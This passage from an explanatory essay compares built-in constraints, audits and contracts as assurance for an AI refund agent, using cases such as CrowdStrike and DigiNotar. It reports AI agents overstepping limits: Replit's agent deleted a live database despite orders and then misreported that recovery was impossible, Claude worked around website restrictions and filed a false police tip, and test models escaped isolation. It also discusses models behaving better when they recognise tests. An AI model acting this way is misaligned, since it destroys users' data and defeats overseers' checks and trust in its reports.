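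Regulators nevertheless certify airliners, because a clean record is stronger evidence of safety once engineers have analysed the design. A modest amount of testing can then support a claim about safety in the first year, when few aircraft are flying, and the first year's experience supports a claim about the second. A retailer could also expand its use of the refund agent in stages, but without a comparable analysis of the model, each clean stage would justify only a small expansion.

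This limit can affect Claim B even in a shop. If the retailer would tolerate one leak in ten years, or one per million requests, it would need three million requests without a leak to show that the agent meets that standard, which would take 30 years of business. Simulated requests are quicker, and at five cents each they would cost only $150,000. A program could check them for leaks by watching for marked data at outside addresses. But an attacker will look for a request that nobody simulated, so the failure rate in the simulation may be a poor estimate of the rate under attack.

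A second model can also check the first, but this helps much less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses one case in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the independence assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent passed its work to another. When both agents used the same Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one did. With that much overlap, two agents that each failed 1% of the time would both fail about 0.95% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

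Using a different model for the second agent weakened the link significantly, but choosing one from a different vendor made no clear further difference. A retailer that adds a checker should measure how often both models fail on the same requests rather than multiply their separate error rates.

### Tests that the model recognises

deVadoss cites two studies in which language models behaved differently when they inferred that they were being evaluated or trained, and calculates the effect on an audit. Suppose an agent misstates the refund policy 3% of the time in real use, but recognises test questions and makes 90% fewer mistakes on them. Its chance of giving 299 correct replies in a row rises from about 1 in 9,000 to 41%. This can happen even if the auditor acts honestly and calculates the bound correctly.

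More test questions don't remove this error, because they only measure the agent's test behaviour more precisely. The remedy is to draw the sample secretly from real requests, as in deVadoss's sealed audit. The same sample can be used to grade the auditor. If the auditor predicted a failure rate *r* and the true rate is *p*, a standard scoring rule gives an average penalty of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

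which is lowest when *r* = *p*. An auditor who reports what the agent does in tests will, on average, score worse than one who predicts what it does in use. The difference can be small, though. With a true rate of 3%, predicting 0.3% adds only about 0.0007 to an average penalty of 0.029, so it would take a great many cases to expose the worse auditor.

Some agents also change without anyone updating them, for example because they remember earlier sessions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and finds eight assumptions behind them that AI agents weaken. One is that the system stays the same between testing and use. The paper concludes that broad claims about how an agent will behave lack support, but that narrower claims are still possible as methods mature, including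 claims about limits that code enforces while the agent runs.

### Audits inside attested hardware

Attestation can make an audit easier to check. The supplier loads its model into a sealed part of a server, and the auditor loads the test questions and a program to score the answers. The hardware then signs a record containing the result and digests of the model, the questions and the scoring program. A buyer can check the signature and compare the model's digest with the one the supplier's working servers report.

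The supplier doesn't have to show anyone its model, and the auditor can keep the questions secret to reuse them. An auditor who wanted to please a client, as many in Gujarat apparently did, could no longer invent the score, and the supplier couldn't pass the audit with one model and sell another.

A model that recognises tests could still pass the audit. An auditor could also choose easy questions, and the buyer might not find out because the questions are secret. For claim C, a program would have to judge whether each reply was misleading, and that program would probably be another language model that also makes errors. If people judged the replies instead, the buyer would have to trust their judgement. The refund agent also depends on order records and payment tools, so the signed result covers only part of the system unless the audit includes copies of them.

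The hardware for such audits exists, since Apple's system runs large models on attested chips from NVIDIA and Intel. The audits offer strong protection against a faked result but almost none against a badly designed test, so whether they would be worth the trouble depends on which risk worries the buyer.

### Seeing a breach and proving it

The parties to a contract can easily read it, but its value depends on what they can learn about each other's conduct and prove to a court. Economists distinguish between what a party can observe and what it can verify to an outsider. For example, a retailer may be quite sure that its supplier has become careless but have no evidence that would persuade a judge.

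Payment records can settle most disputes about claim A. If the supplier keeps them, the retailer should insist on its own copy, because the supplier could otherwise alter them.

With claim B, the retailer may observe a leak but be unable to prove who caused it. Suppose 40 customers receive scam emails quoting their order numbers. The retailer knows somebody has leaked its data, but the supplier, the courier and the payment company all had copies. One easy precaution is to add a few invented customers to each company's copy, with a different email address in each. If a scam email arrives at an address that only the supplier was given, that is evidence against the supplier. This works for a stolen customer list, but not when the agent sends one order history to the wrong person.

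For claim C, the retailer can usually prove what the agent wrote, as Jake Moffatt did with a screenshot. He also had an Air Canada employee's admission that the words were misleading. Without an admission, the two sides may argue over whether an answer was wrong or merely incomplete. They can reduce such disputes by agreeing in advance on a sampling method and an independent person whose verdicts both will accept.

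Contracts can also change who must produce the evidence. The retailer could require the supplier to keep complete logs, with any missing log counting as a breach. A dispute about what the agent did would then become a simpler dispute about whether the log exists.

The retailer can also switch suppliers without proving anything, but that does little to help customers. They are rarely parties to the agreement and may never have heard of the supplier. They usually can't inspect the logs, read the agreement's terms or tell whether the retailer has enforced them.

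### A rule and a failure rate

A test score is not evidence that an agent obeys a rule, and a rule is not evidence that the agent rarely makes mistakes, though suppliers sometimes present them that way. An enforced rule makes a certain action impossible, whatever the agent reads or decides, as long as certain assumptions hold. A certified failure rate is an estimate, with a stated confidence, of how often something goes wrong for a particular mixture of requests. It applies only until the system or the requests change.

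For claim A, 299 test requests with no unapproved refund would support only the conclusion that the rate is below 1%, which at 100,000 requests a year could mean almost 1,000 unapproved refunds. Tests are still useful alongside a reading of the rule, but as a way to find mistaken assumptions, for example by trying to issue store credit or use the same approval twice.

A proof of claim A doesn't show how often staff approve refunds they should refuse. It also doesn't help with claim C, for which a measured error rate may be the best evidence available. Claim B needs both kinds of evidence. An engineer can verify that a system like FIDES compares labels correctly, but estimating how many of the labels are wrong requires sampling the retailer's data.

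| | Claim A: no refund above $200 without approval | Claim B: no customer data to outside addresses | Claim C: correct statements about the refund policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Built-in constraint** | An engineer can read the rule or prove it correct, and attestation can show that a server runs it. On trust: that no other route pays refunds, and that approvals are genuine. | An engineer can verify the code that compares labels. On trust: the labels, the hardware, and the absence of indirect leaks. | An engineer can verify that the agent displays a fixed policy text. Nobody can verify what it adds in its own words this way. |
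| **Audit and certification** | An auditor can trace every payment route in days. On trust: the auditor's honesty, and that nothing has changed since. | An auditor can find frequent leaks by sampling, but would need millions of clean requests to rule out a rare one. | An auditor can show an error rate below 1% with 299 correct replies. On trust: the sample, the judge, and that the agent behaves the same outside tests. |
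| **Contract** | The retailer can prove a breach cheaply from its own payment records. | The retailer may notice a leak but struggle to prove its source without full logs or marked records. | The retailer can prove what the agent wrote. Whether it was misleading, and how often, is open to dispute unless both sides agreed on a method. |

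## How each one fails

A relying party always has to trust something it cannot check, such as an approval record or an auditor's honesty, and sometimes that trust is mistaken. How bad the result is depends on the four measures of graceful failure: detection, spread, reversibility and compensation. One plausible view is that built-in constraints do worst on these measures and contracts do best.

In *Regulation by Software*, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2005) gives reasons to think that built-in constraints can fail. He objects to Lessig's comparison of code with architecture because software is much more fragile than a building. Changing a single bit can break a working program. Software has bugs because it is complex, and a hacker who replaces a program that enforces a rule gains the same complete control that its programmer had.

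Software also acts immediately and without human review. Someone looking for a loophole in a program finds out in milliseconds whether an attempt worked and can automate the search, whereas a loophole in a law may take years to test, and a judge may still refuse to allow it. Suppose the rule for claim A compares the amount of a refund with 200 but ignores the currency. The payment system would then pay every refund of 200 Kuwaiti dinars, worth roughly $650, without approval, though a clerk would probably query it.

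Human supervisors may not help much, because a working system produces huge logs and the supervisors don't always know what to look for in them. Grimmelmann compares the search to hunting for "the broken needle in a field covered two feet deep in other needles".

This argument is weaker for programs small enough to read or verify, such as LeanGuard's rules and the seL4 kernel. Grimmelmann still thinks software is a good way to enforce rules in online marketplaces, where the rules are simple and well understood. He recommends asking in each case how much a sudden failure would matter.

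### Failing open and failing closed

Engineers can partly choose what happens when a check breaks. A check fails open if the system allows actions when the check doesn't return a result, and fails closed if the system blocks them. An electric lock on a fire exit should fail open when the power goes out, but the lock on a vault should fail closed.

Suppose the retailer's payment system loses contact with the record of approvals for a day. At 5,000 refunds a year above $200, about 14 customers are due one that day. If the rule for claim A fails closed, they wait until the next day. If it fails open, the system pays them without approval, and anyone who discovers this can request more refunds. LeanGuard, for example, fails closed.

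Failing closed also makes a fault easier to notice. Fourteen customers waiting for their money will complain, but customers who receive an unapproved refund have little reason to report it, so a rule that fails open can stay broken for months.

Blocking an action can also cause harm. A hospital records system that refuses all access during a network fault could endanger patients. Many hospitals therefore have an emergency override, which lets a doctor open a record without the usual permission but logs the access for later review.

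### Replit's deleted database

Replit is a service whose AI agent writes and runs software for its users. One user, Jason Lemkin, runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He said the agent deleted his production database, which held live data, even though he had told it not to change any code without permission (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database*, 2025).

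This is better described as a missing constraint than a failed one. Lemkin's order was an instruction to the model, and nothing outside the model stopped the agent from reaching the live data during development work.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the system back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually anyway. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently, so users should check an agent's account of its own mistakes against another source.

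Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported, and said engineers had worked over the weekend to start separating the two databases. In a statement quoted by The Stack, he said the separation would "prevent this categorically".

According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, while the published app has a separate address for the production database. For most apps, the agent can view live data only through a read-only copy. An agent that ignored an order to leave the live data alone would therefore have no direct way to delete it.

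The agent writes the app's code, and the published app has to write to the live database. A bug in that code could still erase live data once the user publishes the app, so backups are as necessary as before.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. A restriction that can be worked around may make an action less likely, but it doesn't meet Anderson's condition that every attempt must pass through the check.

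Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the tip had named a real person and a detective had believed it, it could have done serious harm in those two months.

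Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This constraint is much simpler, and easier to check, than a set of rules about what Claude may do on each website. But customers use Claude on the live internet, and tests without internet access may miss the behaviour that caused the trouble.

Cutting a system off from the internet can also fail. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers an earlier disclosure, from July, in which Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected. That month, OpenAI also disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into another company's systems. Anyone who relies on isolation should therefore have somebody test it regularly and watch for connections that ought to be impossible.

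### When the protection causes the harm

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a good example of the sudden failure Grimmelmann described. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a company's computers for signs of attack. On 19 July it sent out new detection rules for Windows. One rule needed 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20, and the attempt to read the missing one crashed the computer.

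CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted. Technicians often had to start a machine in recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July.

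The damage was so great partly because Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, where an error can stop the whole machine. An error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program. Falcon runs in the kernel to see everything on the computer and resist tampering by an attacker, which helps it act as a reference monitor. But a large commercial product with frequently changing rules is much too big for the complete analysis that Anderson wanted.

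CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the update to a small share of computers first. If it had started with 1%, about 85,000 computers would have crashed before anyone stopped the update. The company now releases such updates in stages.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights because of the outage and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions, which is less than 2% of Delta's figure. They also said that Delta had refused help and had recovered more slowly than other airlines.

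Delta sued in Georgia, where a liability cap generally does not protect a company that was grossly negligent. Delta argued that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed, including the claim of gross negligence, without deciding whether Delta was right. The cap was supposed to settle in advance who would bear a loss, but ten months after the outage the companies were still arguing about whether it applied.

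Delta's passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike. Some airline passengers sued the company anyway, and a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025.

### DigiNotar

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that it has reached the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011, browsers accepted a certificate for almost any website from any authority they trusted, so a break-in at one small authority could endanger users of nearly every site.

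DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. It had passed the outside audits it needed for that work. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, describe what the security firm Fox-IT found when it investigated the company:

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder breaks into DigiNotar's outer network |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the certificate servers |
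| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers false certificates and revokes those it knows of |
| 28 August | A Gmail user posts a browser warning about a false Google certificate |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

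The break-in therefore went unnoticed for 32 days. DigiNotar found it through a daily automatic test that checked issued certificates against the company's records. The test had been broken, and it raised the alarm on the day somebody repaired it. DigiNotar then believed it had contained the problem, and the public learned nothing for another 40 days.

During August, somebody used the false Google certificate to impersonate Google and intercept people's connections. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 internet addresses from which browsers had checked that certificate with DigiNotar, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain, since several can share an address and some old browsers never checked. The attacker may have read their messages and collected their passwords. Changing a password afterwards would not have made the old messages private again. The interception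 could have had terrible consequences in a country where the authorities imprison dissidents.

Auditors had approved DigiNotar despite serious weaknesses. SC Magazine, citing Fox-IT's interim findings, reported that important servers had easily guessed passwords, out-of-date software and no anti-virus protection. The intruder tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were kept on servers the intruder controlled. Investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out more.

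Browsers could check with DigiNotar's server whether a certificate was still valid, but the server failed open, meaning that it did not reject certificates DigiNotar had no record of issuing. DigiNotar followed Fox-IT's advice on 1 September and made the server fail closed, so that it approved only certificates on a list of known valid ones. Google's Chrome browser had already blocked the false certificate for the user who raised the alarm, because it had an extra check for Google's own sites.

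Withdrawing trust was disruptive because nobody could be sure which of DigiNotar's certificates were genuine. The Dutch government's certificates stayed in use until 28 September, 25 days after the government publicly withdrew its trust. The tax administration kept some of its certificates longer, after taking extra precautions and accepting the remaining risk.

### Public logs of certificates

The DigiNotar case helped persuade engineers at Google to develop Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which issuers record the certificates they create. Nobody can remove an entry without being detected. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to appear in these logs, so an attacker who obtains a false certificate must log it publicly or Chrome will reject it.

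A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. Google did this in 2015 and discovered that the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission, which Google might never have found out under the old system.

The logs don't stop an issuer from making a false certificate, and they help only if somebody reads them. In September 2025, the internet company Cloudflare disclosed that a Croatian issuer had created 12 unauthorised certificates for one of its best-known services. The first dated from February 2024, so it had been publicly visible for about a year and a half before anybody reported the problem. Cloudflare admitted that it should have noticed sooner.

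It would be harder to do the same for AI audits. Google could recognise a false certificate from the log entry alone, because it knew which certificates it had requested. A list of SOC 2 reports would show that an auditor had signed them but not whether the auditor had tested anything. That question arose about Delve only after a leak. Including the full reports might still help, since readers could then spot hundreds with the same wording. The problems that certification missed in the Boeing 737 MAX came to light only after two crashes.

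### Character.AI's promises in bankruptcy

A contract only works if there is somebody to enforce it against. Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Families had also sued it, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

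Character.AI's proposed asset sale included users' conversations. The company had more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), which also announced that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. They argued that Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

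Such a promise is hard to enforce against a bankrupt company. The company told users in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. In such a sale, people with claims generally have to seek payment from the proceeds and can't pursue the buyer. Most would receive only part of what the company owed them, and it isn't obvious how much money a broken promise about private conversations is worth.

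The contract for the main sale went further. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the version that Character.AI and a company called Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November. In it, Character.AI made statements about users' consent and age checks, but these would expire when the sale closed. The contract also required a court order that let the chats move without further consent and protected the buyer from claims over earlier conversations. The buyer made no commitments in the contract about privacy or safety after the sale.

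The states had proposed nine conditions for protecting users' data. Rijo (2026) found that an earlier template for the sale contract contained none of them (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid that Character.AI valued at over $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. If the two payments brought in $44.7 million in cash and valid claims came to $100 million, creditors would get less than 45 cents on the dollar on average, even before legal costs.

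Character.AI denied selling data to a data buyer, explaining in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories. The distinction is reasonable, and many users would be upset to lose their chats. But someone who told a chatbot about their depression trusted Character.AI, not a company they had never heard of. Constantin reported that the only bidder disclosed by late November had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it.

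The announcement also said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The states' pressure may well have contributed to this exclusion. But the exclusion depends on Character.AI knowing users' ages, so it could miss a 15-year-old who had registered as an adult.

Bankruptcy law did give people a chance to object before the chats were sold. If a company's privacy policy forbids a transfer of personal data, a US court must hold a hearing and appoint an independent privacy ombudsman before it can approve the transfer. As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

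A built-in constraint would have protected users better here. If Character.AI had automatically deleted chats after 30 days, or encrypted them so only the user could read them, the company would have had little to sell. Users would have lost some convenience, and the company would have had more trouble monitoring conversations for signs of danger.

### Whether contracts fail most gently

The cases give a mixed picture:

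| Case | How quickly noticed | How far it spread | Whether people could reverse it | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit: no constraint on the agent | Quickly, by the user | One customer's database | Yes, the user recovered the data | A promised refund |
| Anthropic: restrictions with a way round | After two months in the police case | Several websites | Little lasting harm, according to Anthropic | Little loss to compensate |
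| CrowdStrike: faulty protective software | Within 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers | Mostly, after days of manual work | In dispute, with a cap below 2% of Delta's claimed loss |
| DigiNotar: approval of an insecure issuer | After 32 days by the company and 72 by the public | About 300,000 internet addresses | No, the attacker may have read private messages | Unlikely, as the issuer went bankrupt |
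| Character.AI: promises by an insolvent company | Before the sale closed | Potentially millions of users' chats | Only before the buyer receives them | Doubtful for users |

The CrowdStrike failure supports Grimmelmann's view that software can fail suddenly and on a huge scale, but people noticed it almost immediately and could repair most of the damage. DigiNotar's failure affected far fewer people but was worse in every other respect. These five famous cases show that no source of assurance is the worst on all four measures, but they can't show how often each source fails.

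Contracts seem to do less harm when they fail, partly because a contract can't crash a computer. This is an advantage over a constraint like Falcon, which can cause harm that would not have happened without it. But many constraints can't do much harm of this kind. If the rule for claim A fails open, the retailer is about as well off as it would have been with only a contract, unless it had dropped other precautions because it relied on the rule.

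A contract does little to contain harm because its remedies usually come late, as they would for a Pentagon supplier. In the earlier example of a $2 million leak and a $100,000 cap, the retailer can't prove every breach, so it would recover only $25,000 per leak on average, or 1.25% of the harm. The customers whose data leaked might receive none of that.

Some contract terms, such as a duty to report breaches promptly or a right to suspend the service, can limit the damage, but only if someone acts on them in time. The legal system's main strength, which Grimmelmann identified, is that people can step in when a rule is about to produce a bad result. The 42 attorneys general did this for Character.AI's users, but a small retailer's customers can't expect the same scrutiny of its supplier agreement.

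The kind of harm often matters more than which source of assurance failed. Suppose the rule for claim A fails open, and the agent pays two $350 refunds a day that staff would have refused. Over 30 days, the fault costs $21,000. With a daily list of unapproved refunds, staff would catch it after one day, when it had cost $700. For claim B, equally quick detection would prevent further leaks but could not undo the first.

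## Combining the three: payment cards and the refund agent

Since each source of assurance fails in a different way, using all three seems sensible. The payment-card industry has done this for years. It put chips in cards (a built-in constraint), made shops pass security checks (certification), and changed its contracts so that a shop or bank without chip equipment would pay for certain types of fraud.

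### The chip and the liability shift

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so data copied from one payment is useless for the next, as long as the terminal reads the chip.

Many countries adopted chip cards in the 2000s, often because their governments pushed for them. The United States left the matter to card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, whose rules bind the banks that issue cards and the shops that accept them. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains that the networks changed who pays for fraud instead of requiring chips. Until October 2015, the issuing bank generally paid for fraud in shops. After that, the shop paid for counterfeit fraud if the bank had issued a chip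 card and the shop couldn't read the chip. The bank still paid if both had adopted chips or neither had.

Chip payments grew from less than 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, according to *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025). Small shops had less reason to switch quickly. In the first year, merchants lost a little over $9 to fraud for every $10,000 of magnetic-stripe payments. At that rate, a shop taking $200,000 a year in these payments would lose about $180, possibly less than the price of a new terminal. A source in eWeek's *Retail, Certification Delays Slow Chip-Card Changeover* made the same point about convenience stores with an average sale of $6. Like any supplier under a contract, a shop had a financial reason to take the precaution only if it cost less than the liability it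 removed.

Certification also delayed some shops. A terminal needed certifying before it could process chip payments, and a shop that had installed one remained liable while it waited. In an early survey that eWeek reported, 44% of merchants had chip terminals but only 29% were using them.

### What happened to fraud

Visa (2019) reported that counterfeit fraud, in dollars, was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015 at US merchants that had upgraded to chip readers. Criminals could have moved to shops without them, so the 62% fall across all merchants is better evidence that the chip worked.

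Later figures for debit cards are less encouraging. The table gives counterfeit fraud in dollars per $10,000 of in-person payments, from Hayashi and a 2026 update by the Kansas City Fed:

| Debit networks | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and similar, which traditionally used signatures | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Others, which traditionally used PINs | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

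In Australia and France, the rate for credit and debit cards together was only about 0.1 in 2021. The difference may be partly because American terminals could still read the stripe when a chip failed. Criminals exploit this by copying a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip. These figures don't necessarily contradict Visa's, which end in early 2019 and presumably include credit cards.

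Fraud also moved online, where a chip can't check a typed card number. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud per dollar spent hardly changed. Remote spending was growing anyway, but more slowly than remote fraud.

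The chip was the main thing that stopped counterfeits, and the 2015 liability shift got American shops to install terminals that could read it. Chips had been available for more than a decade by then, but shops had little reason to buy terminals while banks paid for the fraud. Online fraud had no equally simple technical fix, and it kept rising even though merchants were generally liable for it both before and after 2015.

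Other countries reached near-complete adoption through government initiatives, so liability was not the only possible way to drive adoption. Bad publicity may also have helped. After thieves stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013, its finance chief told the Senate that the company was speeding up a $100 million investment in chip technology.

Hayashi and colleagues found that merchants lost about 2 cents per $10,000 to fraud on chip payments, compared with over $9 on stripe payments. The gap mostly reflects who paid for the fraud, not how much the chip prevented, because banks generally pay for fraud on chip payments.

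### What the PCI checks added

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is the card networks' set of rules for protecting card data. A shop's bank requires the shop to comply. Most online shops complete a self-assessment questionnaire and pass an automated scan every three months, and only large merchants need an on-site audit.

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested the scans by building an online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They had six companies scan it, fixed whatever each one insisted on, and asked for another scan. All six certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best scanner found 21 of the 29 detectable flaws, while the worst, which the standard's governing council had not approved, found seven and required only three fixes.

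The researchers then ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real websites that took card payments. Of these, 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but some banks may not have been checking.

Passing an on-site assessment doesn't keep intruders out either. Mulligan testified in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2014) that Target obtained its PCI certification in September 2013. Intruders got in on 12 November and took data from about 40 million cards. According to *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014), the assessor, Trustwave, had also cleared at least six other companies that later suffered breaches. A large assessor will have some clients that suffer breaches even if it does good work, so that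 number means little unless we know how many clients Trustwave had.

Defenders of the standard can cite Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017). Verizon had investigated nearly 300 card-data breaches since 2010, and none of the companies was fully compliant when it was breached. Vijayan (2015) noted that the standard's council used such cases in a circular argument. The council argued that a fully compliant company can't be breached, so any breached company must have been non-compliant.

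Full compliance is also very hard to achieve. Target's assessment covered about 300 requirements. If a company had a 99% chance of meeting each one, independently, it would have a 5% chance of meeting them all. An investigator looking for a lapse after a breach will therefore usually find one. Still, 55% of the companies Verizon assessed in 2016 were fully compliant at an interim check, so finding no fully compliant companies among 300 that were breached is some evidence that compliance helps. The evidence would be stronger if Verizon had examined both groups equally closely.

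Companies also let their protections lapse between audits. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* found that only 14.3% of companies were fully compliant at the interim check in 2023, though nearly all had passed an earlier assessment. Verizon attributes part of the fall to the work of moving to a new version of the standard. On average, the companies were missing only 4.5% of the required controls, but one missing control may be enough to let an attacker in.

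Contracts pushed shops towards both chips and PCI certificates, but with very different results. Under the liability shift, a shop could avoid paying for counterfeit-card fraud only if it had a working chip terminal. To meet its bank's PCI requirement, a small shop needed a passing scan, and the cheapest scanning service in the test cost about $240 a year. A shop that wanted only the certificate had no reason to choose a more thorough scanner, which would give it more to fix.

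### When one source strengthens or displaces another

Two sources of assurance strengthen each other when one supplies something the other lacks. A contract can give a supplier a reason to build a constraint. The constraint's logs can then provide the evidence the contract requires, and an auditor can look for ways to bypass the constraint.

One source displaces another when people drop a precaution because they think something else now covers it. Verizon observed in 2017 that companies tend to lose focus once they achieve compliance, and wrongly assume that being compliant means being secure. Suppose a retailer's agent makes 150 wrong refunds a year and staff checks catch 80% of them, so 30 go through. The retailer switches to a certified agent that makes 100 wrong refunds a year, and stops the checks. The number that go through rises from 30 to 100, even though the certificate was accurate.

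The card networks dropped their signature requirement in 2018, after chips had spread. But a chip shows that the card is genuine, not that the person holding it owns it. On Visa, Mastercard and similar networks, fraud with lost or stolen debit cards rose from $1.60 per $10,000 in 2015 to $4.80 in 2023. Cashiers rarely studied signatures, so dropping them probably explains little of this rise. The lack of PINs is a more likely cause, since many other countries introduced chips and PINs together.

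Moving liability to one party can also weaken another's incentive to prevent fraud. A shop can buy a chip terminal but can't make a bank's cards require a PIN. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* shows that the issuing banks' share of debit fraud losses fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023. The merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9%, and the cardholders' from under 2% to 21.8%. Hayashi couldn't explain the cardholders' growing losses, because neither the law nor the networks' rules on consumer protection had changed by 2021.

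For the refund agent, each party should be liable for what it controls. The supplier should pay if its code lets an unapproved refund through, and the retailer should pay if its staff approve a bad one.

### Why extra layers add less than they seem to

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of failures get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

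Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses come from one cause that defeats all three. That cause lets through 0.2 × 10% = 2% of failures. All three checks also miss another 0.05% or so by chance. About 20 failures in 1,000 now get past all three checks, up from 1 in 1,000.

For *n* checks that each miss a fraction *m* of failures, with a fraction *s* of all failures hidden from every check by the shared cause, the fraction that gets through is

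*s* + (1 − *s*) × ((*m* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*))^*n*

With *m* at 10% and *s* at 2%, two checks let through 2.7% of failures, three let through 2.05%, and four let through 2.00%, so the fourth check adds almost nothing. Halving the shared cause, *s*, to 1% would cut the figure for three checks to about 1.1%, even if each check still missed 10% overall.

The PCI scanners had this problem. Two of the six companies used the same scanning engine, though one charged $495 a year and the other $2,995, so a shop that bought both would have paid twice for the same check. If the five separate engines had missed flaws independently, the expected number missed by all five would have been about 0.5 out of 29. All five missed the same seven, including one that let an attacker get past the administrator's login. Rahaman and colleagues then tried four general-purpose website scanners on those seven flaws, and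 together they found only two. Some flaws are hard for any scanner to find from outside, so buying more scans doesn't help much.

For the refund agent, all three sources of assurance could fail because of one incomplete list. The supplier lists the tools that can pay customers. Its engineers attach the $200 rule to each listed tool, the auditor tests those tools, and the retailer reviews their records. If someone forgot to list a store-credit tool, none of the three would cover it. The auditor can avoid this by starting from the retailer's bank and store-credit accounts and tracing each payment back to the tool that made it.

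A contract can give people a reason to run the checks well, and it can provide compensation for some of the losses from errors the checks miss. It doesn't detect anything itself, so it doesn't count as another check in this calculation.

### Claim A: a rule, and an audit of the rule

The retailer should rely mainly on the payment system's $200 rule, in the version that adds up each customer's refunds and fails closed. Before launch and whenever someone adds a tool, an auditor should confirm that every payment route passes through the rule and try to get around it.

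The supplier should promise in the contract to repay any unapproved refund that its code lets through, and the retailer should check a daily list of large refunds in case the rule fails.

This does not cover bad approvals by staff. If staff wrongly approve 1% of the 5,000 refunds above $200 each year, and these average $350, the retailer loses $17,500 even though claim A still holds. Fraudsters may also adapt, as card thieves did by moving online, and spread their requests over many accounts. The retailer should therefore watch for a cluster of refunds just below the limit. The rule also does not help customers whose valid requests the agent refuses.

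### Claim B: labels, and less data to lose

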